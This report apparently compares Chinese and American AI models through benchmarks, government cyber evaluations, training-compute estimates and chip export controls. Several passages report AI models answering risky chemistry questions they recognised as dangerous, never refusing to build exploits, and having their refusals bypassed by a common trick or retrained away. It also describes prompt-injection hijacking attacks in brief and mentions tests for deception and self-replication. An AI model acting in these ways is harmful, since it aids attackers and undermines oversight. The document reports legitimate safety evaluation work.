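Epoch's more recent figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is close to comparing China with the United States because nearly all the leading Chinese models have been open. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that open models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026, with an average gap of 8 points. These two numbers seem inconsistent at first, because Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a gain of 8 points would take almost seven months.

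The likely explanation is that progress comes in jumps. When an American company releases a much better model, the gap in points widens the same day, but the lag in months does not, because it is still counted from the day an American model first passed the Chinese one. A four-month lag can therefore accompany a lead that would take more than four months to close.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch rated DeepSeek V3.2 at 144.6, with a confidence interval from 141.0 to 147.2. That six-point range equals about five months of progress at the frontier, so for a single model the difference between a four-month lag and a seven-month lag may be noise. Averages over many months are more reliable.

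In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry measured only cybersecurity, using a separate Epoch index called the Cyber ECI. GLM-5.3 scored what the best closed models had scored six to seven months earlier. Tom's Hardware reported this as a gap "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. Because the index covers only cybersecurity, comparing this gap with the four-month figure from May does not show that China's general lag had grown.

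The measured gap between a Chinese model and its American rivals can depend on the index, even for the same model in the same week. In July scaling01 compared Kimi K3 with the American models closest to it in score and found it about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index and between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind on the ECI. He prefers the ECI as a measure of general ability and treats the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness, which seems right as long as that index consists mostly of coding and agent tasks.

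### What developers put in their launch tables

A developer's own scores are usually the first to appear. Moonshot published results from 35 tests when it announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. By scaling01's count, K3 was ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

So Moonshot's own table did not show that K3 was better than Fable 5, and K3's results against the other two models depend heavily on what Moonshot chose to test. Of the 35 tests, 12 were about images, 12 were agent tasks, eight were coding and only three covered knowledge and reasoning. The table had no tests of very long documents, cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or demanding mathematics, and it didn't show how many tokens the models needed to answer. When Epoch tested K3 on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

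Counting wins makes the choice of tests even more important, because a narrow win counts as much as a large one. K3 was not ahead of Fable 5 on 23 tests. If Moonshot had left out 12 of them, it could have announced that K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the remaining 23, a majority. Moonshot published the unfavourable results, which suggests that it was not choosing tests only to win. The table is good evidence that K3 was close to the American frontier in coding, but it can't show that K3 was close in general.

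Z.ai also published a clear loss in its launch table for GLM-5.3. The table included Terminal-Bench 3.0, which tests whether a model can complete complex jobs by typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.3 scored 28.3% and Claude Opus 5 scored 42.7%, according to Yicai Global's *China's Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3, Says It Leads Open-Source AI Models*. The two models were only three points apart on the Artificial Analysis index.

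Comparing score tables from different developers is harder. Companies use non-standard prompts, and Stanford HAI notes that some models have done worse in independent tests than in their developers' own. A rival laboratory can rerun many public tests through the API, and it has good reason to do so before changing its plans in response to a competitor's table.

### Training for the test

A benchmark loses much of its value if a model has seen the questions during training, because the model can score well by remembering answers. This is called contamination. In a milder and much more common form, a developer finds out which tests its model does badly on, then buys or builds practice tasks that resemble them. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes this as the industry standard in both the United States and China. It describes GLM-5.3's launch scores as genuine, but predicts that the model will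 be narrower than Claude Fable or GPT Sol.

Companies that follow the leaders may benefit more from this practice. American companies pay very large sums for new training environments, which are simulated tasks for reinforcement learning. According to Interconnects, the companies that trail them, many of them Chinese, later buy such environments at a steep discount. The models do learn these tasks, so their scores are not fake, but the scores are a poor guide to how well the models do work that no one has sold environments for.

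Private tests offer a way to check, because developers cannot practise on questions they have never seen. *How far behind are open models* compares open and closed models on nine public and eight private benchmarks, using about 110 data points. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who did the analysis, told Hindustan Times for *China is having another AI moment* that Chinese laboratories seem to "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to. In May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, made a similar estimate of eight months.

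If both sides had prepared equally for public tests, public and private tests should show about the same lag. The difference suggests that around four months of the apparent catching up is specific to well-known benchmarks. This estimate is rough and based on little data, and private tests may also differ in content. GLM-5.2, which came out after Ihle's analysis, was about seven months behind on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and a year behind on SimpleBench, which uses trick questions to test common sense. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a seven-month lag for open models on photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, a subject that few developers can have trained for.

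GLM-5.2 is also the best counter-example. On 19 June, six days after Z.ai announced the model, Artificial Analysis published a new benchmark of office tasks, such as sorting through messy files and weighing conflicting information. Z.ai could not have trained GLM-5.2 for this benchmark, but the model still beat the two-month-old GPT-5.5. The blogger thezvi, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, recommends treating an open model's benchmark scores as an upper limit on its ability. Ihle's results support this on average, but the office benchmark shows that it is too strict as a general rule.

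### Tests that have become too easy

Saturation is a separate problem. Once the best models get nearly everything right, a test can no longer show which is better, and a weaker model seems to have caught up. Exame gives an example from the summer. On one test of terminal work, GLM-5.2 scored 81 and the American model Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85, but on long programming tasks they scored 13 and 26. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, a much harder test of terminal work, GLM-5.2 scored only 4.6%.

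New tests can also exaggerate a gap. GLM-5.3 raised Z.ai's score on Terminal-Bench 3.0 from 4.6% to 28.3% in a single release, so anyone who relied on the first figure would have thought the company was much further behind than it was. Tests are most informative when the models being compared score near the middle of the range. The ECI accounts for this through each benchmark's difficulty and slope, but a simple average does not.

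Faulty questions matter less than some headlines suggest. Stanford HAI reports rates of faulty questions from 2% on one mathematics test to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. However, its chart labels these values "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty. If that is the meaning here, the share of faulty questions in all of GSM8K would be far lower than 42%. Faulty questions also affect American and Chinese models alike, so they add noise to the comparison without clearly favouring one side.

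### Models that are missing from the rankings

Public rankings include only the models that outsiders can test. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected users in April 2026, had no ECI score. scaling01 used Anthropic's in-house version of the index to estimate its score at about 161, compared with 155.5 for Kimi K3 three months later.

Adding Mythos Preview to the chart would not change K3's lag, because the lag is measured from when American models reached K3's level. To include the hidden lead, scaling01 estimated when Chinese models would reach 161, Mythos Preview's estimated score. Extrapolating their trend up to July gives March 2027, 11 months after the restricted launch, with a plausible range of about nine to 14 months. A single strong Chinese release could make this projection wrong, but it is more relevant than K3's lag to anyone worried about which country will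 first have a dangerous ability. Public scores can also understate Chinese abilities, as they do with the hacking skills that Moonshot cut from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The difference between existing models and those on sale may also explain David Sacks' apparent change of mind. In June he put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Within weeks he called GLM-5.2 "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic", which The Next Web (2026) interpreted as conceding rough parity. But Anthropic had switched off Fable 5 for everyone in mid-June, after the Trump administration banned non-Americans from using it, and on 23 June officials were still debating how to release it. Sacks could consistently believe that the United States was more than six months ahead and that GLM-5.2 was about as good as any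 American model then on sale.

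## Official and institute tests of the other country's models

Governments can also test a rival's models themselves. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does this for the United States. In March, NIST (2026) listed "Rapid-fire Evaluation of PRC [People's Republic of China] Frontier Models" among its programmes. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work on cyberattacks. Both bodies have unpublished tests and can run American models without the filters that ordinary users get.

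### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

The fullest example is CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May (CAISI, 2026). CAISI ran the published weights on rented Nvidia chips rather than using DeepSeek's own service, so DeepSeek never saw the questions and could not change the model during the test.

When a tester hosts a model itself, a wrong setting can make the model look worse than it is. CAISI used the settings DeepSeek recommends, then repeated a test DeepSeek had run, the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond, and got the same result. This is good evidence that the model was running properly, but weaker evidence about long tasks with tools, where the result also depends on the program that passes the model's commands to a computer. CAISI used the same simple program and token limits for every model, which is fair but may suit some models better than others.

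CAISI committed in advance to the suite of nine benchmarks in five fields, so it could not drop tests on which DeepSeek did well. DeepSeek could not have trained on two of the benchmarks. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, a model must rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles come from a set that only a few outside parties may have seen.

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
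|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
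| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All fields | Combined ability score | 1,260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own results had shown it performing on par with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. Most of the difference between the two assessments comes from three benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported: PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking puzzles of CTF-Archive-Diamond. V4 Pro scored 14 to 17 points lower than Opus 4.6 on each, but higher on all three mathematics tests.

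The eight-month figure therefore depends on how much weight each field gets. CAISI weighted the five fields equally, so the single cybersecurity test counted as much as the three mathematics tests together. In a rough check using the raw scores, DeepSeek is 14 points behind GPT-5.5 when all nine benchmarks are averaged directly, and 20 points behind when each field is averaged first. CAISI's weighting is the better choice, because three school mathematics contests measure nearly the same thing. But it means that two benchmarks make up two-fifths of the result, and CAISI had to estimate DeepSeek's score on one of them, CTF-Archive-Diamond, from a subset of the tasks.

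### From right answers to an ability score

The combined scores come from Item Response Theory, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. CAISI's version is simpler because it has no separate slope for each benchmark, and it works with single tasks. The probability that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the same curve as in Epoch's formula.

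The odds of success are p / (1 − p), which in this formula equals e^(θ − δ). If two models try the same task, δ cancels out when one model's odds are divided by the other's. The better model's odds are therefore higher by the same factor on every task. CAISI rescales θ so that 200 points multiply the odds by about three. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds should be higher by a factor of

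3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5

CAISI's later reports describe the scale as a factor of ten per 400 points, which would make it 14. With the lower figure, GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving, and 58% of those that DeepSeek solves one time in ten.

The factor of 12.5 applies to the odds of solving a single task, not to a benchmark score, which is an average over easy and hard tasks. DeepSeek scored 44% on PortBench. Multiplying those odds by 12.5 gives 91% for GPT-5.5, which actually scored 78%. If, for example, half the tasks are easy and DeepSeek solves 80% of those and 8% of the hard ones, it scores 44% overall. With 12.5 times the odds on every task, GPT-5.5 would solve 98% of the easy tasks and 52% of the hard ones, or 75% overall. It gains less on the easy tasks because DeepSeek already solves most of them.

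PortBench also fits the formula badly because it gives a model partial credit for the share of hidden checks that its rewritten program passes, whereas the formula treats each task as either solved or failed. The single score also hides how uneven DeepSeek's results are. It tied with GPT-5.5 on one mathematics contest but solved less than half as many hacking puzzles. "Eight months behind" is therefore a fair summary of the whole suite, though it doesn't reliably predict how DeepSeek will do on a particular job.

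### What DeepSeek's answers cost

CAISI also compared DeepSeek V4 Pro's cost with that of an American model. It looked for one that was not significantly worse on public benchmarks and did not cost significantly more per token, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. The comparison used only tasks that both models solved. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

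By list price, however, DeepSeek was more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, at about $2.18 per million tokens compared with about $1.69, in a blend of three input tokens to one output token. But DeepSeek charged only a fifth as much for input its system had recently processed, which matters in long tasks where a model rereads the same text many times. CAISI's measure, the cost of a finished task, captures such differences.

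CAISI's choice of American models for the price comparison is easier to criticise. Its rule excluded any that were much more expensive per token than DeepSeek's, so the comparison could not show how much a customer would save by leaving GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus. CAISI can reply that those models are also more capable, and that a cheaper but weaker model is not good value if it fails. CAISI's comparison is useful because it shows that OpenAI could nearly match DeepSeek's price at the same level of capability. A comparison with the most expensive models would also be useful, because many customers switch from those rather than from GPT-5.4 mini.

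### The Kimi and GLM tests

CAISI had used a similar procedure on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. It found the model to be the most capable from China up to that point, but only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 and still behind GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on hacking and programming tasks. CAISI also tested for political censorship and found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party talking points in the test in Chinese, compared with 7% in English.

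CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. This doesn't prove that the Chinese lag had shrunk from eight months to six, because CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of DeepSeek's weakest benchmarks, when it tested GLM-5.2. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44%, a difference well within the margin of error. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the older Opus 4.6 scored 60% on PortBench.

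Small choices in the test set-up also affected scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower until CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplies. Without that prompt, CAISI would have found a larger gap, which is a reason to be careful with any difference of a few points.

In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was released only four months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gap. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

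GLM-5.2's protections against misuse were mixed. It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to build an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. None of the published hijacking attacks worked on it, though. These attacks hide instructions in an email or document so that a model working on a user's behalf obeys the attacker. DeepSeek's models had done much worse on misuse when CAISI first evaluated them. NIST (2025) reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around refusals, compared with 8% for the American models.

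These safeguard tests compared American models running with their developers' public-service filters against GLM-5.2 running from its bare weights. Z.ai's own service might have blocked more requests. But anyone can run the bare weights and retrain them to remove refusals altogether, so even CAISI's results understate how easy it is to misuse an open-weight model.

### Kimi K3 and simulated attacks

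UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026 and published their first results seven days after its launch. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests.

The first test was ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. A model receives a vulnerable version and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns points at each stage, from making the program crash to running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models, which the agencies did not name, averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

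Kimi K3 scored 32% without reaching the final stage on any of the 41 flaws, whereas the best American models reached it on an average of 20. The earlier stages don't yet give an attacker control, so the difference matters more to a defender than the percentages suggest.

In the second test, called "The Last Ones", a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The agencies estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours.

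| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% |
| Average step reached, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full completions in ten attempts | not given | 1 | 6 and 7 |

TechInformed points out that the steps involve unequal amounts of work. Later ones take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so reaching step 17 probably means doing less than half of the job. The one full completion matters more for security, since an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once. But one success in ten attempts gives little indication of how often Kimi K3 would succeed, because it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

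Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The American models also attempted them, but only because the agencies had switched off the public versions' filters. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once given access. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a path deliberately built in for the attacker, so the result does not extend to well-protected companies.

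Both tests may understate Kimi K3 a little. Each attempt at the network was limited to 100 million tokens, and a model that uses many tokens per step runs out sooner. A limit in dollars would have favoured the cheaper Chinese models. AISI has acknowledged that its set-up probably slightly underestimates open-weight models, because it did not tune the tests to get the most out of them. These factors could hardly explain a score of 0 out of 41 against 20, but they could explain part of the gap on the network.

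Speed also limited the evaluation. The agencies began before Moonshot had published the weights, and they ran only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating rests on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than other models' ratings. Some people in Washington want assessments even sooner. *Red Lines*, a 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese release. CAISI took a month for GLM-5.2. A three-day test could warn of an obvious danger, but it would be a weak basis for estimating how many months behind a model is.

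### Since August

CAISI has changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It does not appear to have published a test of any Chinese model newer than Kimi K3, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its main new tool is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported in October that Scale AI, which built DualChem with the agency, had run about 30 frontier models on it. The models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model answered roughly 67% correctly. Models often recognised a question as risky and answered it anyway.

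The best US models have also improved a lot since July. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder network with no attack path deliberately built in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released a week before Kimi K3, failed every time.

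AISI had again switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no human defenders. A mistake in the network's router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, the complete failure of a leading model from July suggests that a Chinese model can be much better than Kimi K3 and still be far behind. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI plans to try other companies' models on Zero Energy, but AISI has not said whether these will include Chinese ones.

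### Can the official results be trusted?

Nobody outside CAISI can check the PortBench scores, because the tasks are secret. Readers have to trust that the tasks are fair and don't happen to suit American models, and that the marking works. This is a weakness in a test that contributes so much to the gap. The case for secrecy is that it prevents contamination, and Max Fenkell of Scale AI gave FedScoop the same reason for holding back the DualChem questions.

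CAISI could partly address its critics' concerns by publishing a few sample tasks, or old ones after it has replaced them. DeepSeek did as badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, as on CAISI's private tests, and this offers some reassurance about the private results. Results from Håvard Tveit Ihle's private benchmarks are also consistent with CAISI's findings, but Epoch AI estimates a shorter average lag, so CAISI's general estimate is at the longer end of the range.

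Critics also doubt the agency's motives. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and that its chart showed a widening gap while independent measurements showed a roughly constant one. The agency's mandate gives some grounds for suspicion, since its listed tasks include evaluating "adversary" systems and working to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as proof that American AI dominates.

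Yet CAISI has published results that do not fit that message. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its American rival on most tests, that GLM-5.2 was resistant to known hijacking attacks, and that GLM-5.2's hacking skills were only four months behind those of American models. The four-month estimate is at the short end of the British AISI's range, so there is no sign that CAISI exaggerates the American lead in cybersecurity. AISI also put its name to the Kimi K3 results, and Britain has less at stake in the contest between American and Chinese companies.

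A political bias could push the results either way, since a large American lead makes US policy look successful, while a small one helps officials who want more money or tighter export controls. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind over the past year, while people in Washington still describe China as catching up or even winning. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models may differ in ways "ordinary evaluations may not detect". That is true of hidden flaws, which a test of ability would not find. But no evaluation can reassure people who take good results as proof that a model is dangerous and poor results as proof that the test missed something.

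Statistical uncertainty gets too little attention in this argument. NIST's guidance on analysing benchmarks warns that common methods may fail to measure uncertainty properly or to distinguish between different meanings of performance. For example, a model's score on 55 particular mathematics problems is not the same as its ability to solve problems of that kind. CAISI gives margins of error for its ability scores but not for its headline figure of "about 8 months".

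### What Chinese institutes publish about American models

Chinese institutes test American models too, usually as part of a broad survey of risks. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a joint framework for managing frontier risks in 2025. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory then tested models from both countries in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. It set a yellow line for early warning and a red line for unacceptable danger. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks.

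In late 2025, Concordia AI launched a public platform that tracks the risks of about 50 models from Chinese, American and European developers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, runs benchmarks but is not known for detailed reports on individual American models.

Unlike CAISI, Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether any model, from any country, was becoming dangerous, so its results do not include a lag in months or a ranking of nations. They are probably more useful for safety than for tracking a competitor. The 2025 results are also out of date, since the models tested were far weaker at hacking than the ones AISI tested a year later.

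Access explains part of the difference. CAISI can download a Chinese open-weight model, keep an exact copy, choose every setting and repeat the test years later. Chinese testers can do the same with an American model only if its weights are public, and the strongest American models are closed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their models in mainland China, and in 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to Chinese-controlled companies abroad. A Chinese institute may get access through a foreign partner or a reseller, but it may not know which version it is testing. It also has to send its secret test questions to an American company's servers, so they are no longer fully secret.

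CAISI's second advantage is that American developers, under voluntary agreements, let it test their closed models with the outer filters switched off. A Chinese institute that tests the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra on hacking will mostly measure OpenAI's filters, and could conclude that the model is poor at hacking when AISI's results show the opposite.

The imbalance would shrink if Chinese developers stopped releasing their weights. Alibaba offers Qwen4-Max only as a service, so CAISI would have to test whichever version Alibaba was running at the time, on Alibaba's servers and with its filters in place.

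## Technical papers, downloadable weights and chip supply

Any engineer can download and examine the weights that CAISI used to test DeepSeek V4 Pro. An outsider can use a model's weights and the developer's paper to estimate how much computation went into the model and roughly what it cost. Also knowing which chips the developer can get helps predict when its next model will arrive.

### What a release contains

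Outsiders can tell from the dimensions of the weight files how many parameters a model has, how its layers fit together and how many parameters it uses for each token. They depend on the paper to learn how much text the developer used for training, because the files do not include that information.

According to DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens of text. The paper also describes how DeepSeek reduced the computation needed to process long documents. In language models, attention relates each token to the ones before it, and the computation this takes grows with the square of the text's length. V4 keeps a condensed record of earlier text. One of its methods condenses the record moderately and uses only the most relevant entries, while another condenses it much further and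 uses all of them. With a million tokens of text, V4 Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and a tenth of the working memory that DeepSeek V3.2 needed.

DeepSeek also published its post-training recipe. It trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. This is a form of distillation, but from the company's own models.

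Papers reveal less about what a model cost to train. They rarely list failed runs, payments for data or researchers' salaries, and developers choose which other numbers to include. DeepSeek put V3's total chip hours in the paper's abstract but left V4's out of its abstract. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 2.1 million chip hours for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, but not the amount of training text or the cost. V3 took only a third more hours, although it uses about seven times as many parameters per token. OpenAI may have trained gpt-oss on far more text or spent much of the time on reinforcement learning, but outsiders can't tell which without the token count.

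### Where the $5.6 million came from

The industry's best-known cost figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024), which put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. That was surprisingly little for a model that competed with the best American ones.

Anyone can check the amount of calculation with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model multiplies and adds about once per active parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total is

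6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with the first US export controls. The main training took 2.664 million chip hours. Extending the model to longer documents took another 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. The total is 2.788 million hours, or about 57 days on the whole cluster. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip hour, this comes to $5.576 million.

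The hours are believable, because *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict the cost of a model like V3 and arrived at 2.5 million hours. Its dollar estimate was only $2.9 million because it assumed a rent of little more than a dollar an hour. Two openly documented models from outside China, Switzerland's Apertus and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3, offer another check. The last two columns are calculated from the rule and the published hours.

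| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Chip hours | Operations | Operations per chip hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 2.79 million | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Apertus | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | about 6 million | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| Olmo 3 | 32 billion | 6.1 trillion | 1.38 million | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.9 × 10¹⁸ |

DeepSeek got slightly more out of each chip hour than the other two developers, as expected given that it did much of the calculation in a faster, less precise number format. A developer could still pass this check by understating the amount of text and the chip hours by the same proportion.

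DeepSeek-V3 needed far fewer GPU-hours to train than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, almost entirely because of its mixture-of-experts design. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's 2.788 million hours with Llama's 30.84 million, which is 11 times as many. Both models were trained on similar amounts of text, but Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, also 11 times as many as V3 uses.

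The $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for V3 covers only the final training run. DeepSeek stated that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the design, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. *Olmo 3* (2025) shows how much computing time such experiments can add. At one stage of post-training, the developers tried four settings, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. That experiment took about 37,000 chip hours, seven times what DeepSeek counted for all of V3's post-training. The Olmo team therefore preferred to report elapsed time, 56 days on 1,024 chips, and warned that even this mostly covers applying a recipe they had already found.

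The $5.6 million is thus a credible estimate of the cost of repeating V3's training with a known method. It doesn't measure DeepSeek's total spending on developing the model. Osmonbekov reported that US agencies allege distillation let the company understate that total.

### The same calculation for 2026

For V4 Pro, the rule gives

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴

V4 Pro's training compute is three times V3's and about a fiftieth of Luong's figure for Grok 4. If DeepSeek got as much computation out of each chip hour as it did with V3, training V4 Pro took about 8.2 million chip hours, which would cost $16.5 million at $2 an hour.

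The V4 estimate is rougher than the one for V3. DeepSeek may have used different chips, and the rule leaves out the extra computation needed for attention over long texts. It also leaves out most post-training, which has grown greatly. The Chinese developer MiniMax ran 512 H800s for three weeks on reinforcement learning alone for its M1 model, using over 50 times the GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3's post-training. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning for each of V4 Pro's specialists, so the model's total cost is probably well above $16.5 million.

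Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion parameters per token. If Moonshot trained it on as much text as DeepSeek used for V4 Pro, the rule gives 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, or about 17.5 million H800 hours. Moonshot would have needed about 12,000 of these chips to finish in two months.

Analysts can't do this calculation for the leading American models, because their sizes are known only from hints. scaling01 relied on a remark by Michael Truell, the head of the coding company Cursor, that Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT models were about as large as Cursor's own 1.5-trillion-parameter model. The figure of 10 trillion parameters for Claude Mythos is a rumour. Even a reliable total would not be enough, because the rule uses the number of active parameters. Using V4 Pro's total instead would overestimate its training compute by a factor of 33.

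### Chips as a forecast

A developer has to secure chips months before it can release a large model, so chip supply can give early warning. Clues appear in company accounts and customs figures. Nvidia recorded a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold H20s, another chip made for China, after Washington began to require licences for them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), customs figures showed Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rising into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips as controls on China tightened in the early 2020s.

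Some of these chips may have been smuggled into China, but Chinese companies could rent many of them outside the country. Customs figures and satellite images can't show who rents a chip, although the images do show new buildings and power lines. Reporters sometimes find out who the customers are. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* relays a New York Times account of a Malaysian data centre called A201, due to open in 2027 with Nvidia servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Its expected customer is a large Chinese technology company.

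Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If Malaysia enforces this, analysts will have much better figures for the number of chips there, but not for how tenants use them.

### Washington restricts rented chips

Until November 2026, the law on renting advanced chips was unclear. A US rule from October 2023 barred exports of these chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether renting counted. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was not an export.

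On 15 November BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from getting around the chip controls by renting chips abroad. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to one data centre or to several that share work, and that it can also cover chips installed long ago if their use changes. Renting chips to train a model for a Chinese company also requires a licence, even if somebody else is the tenant, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant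 Computing Power* (2026).

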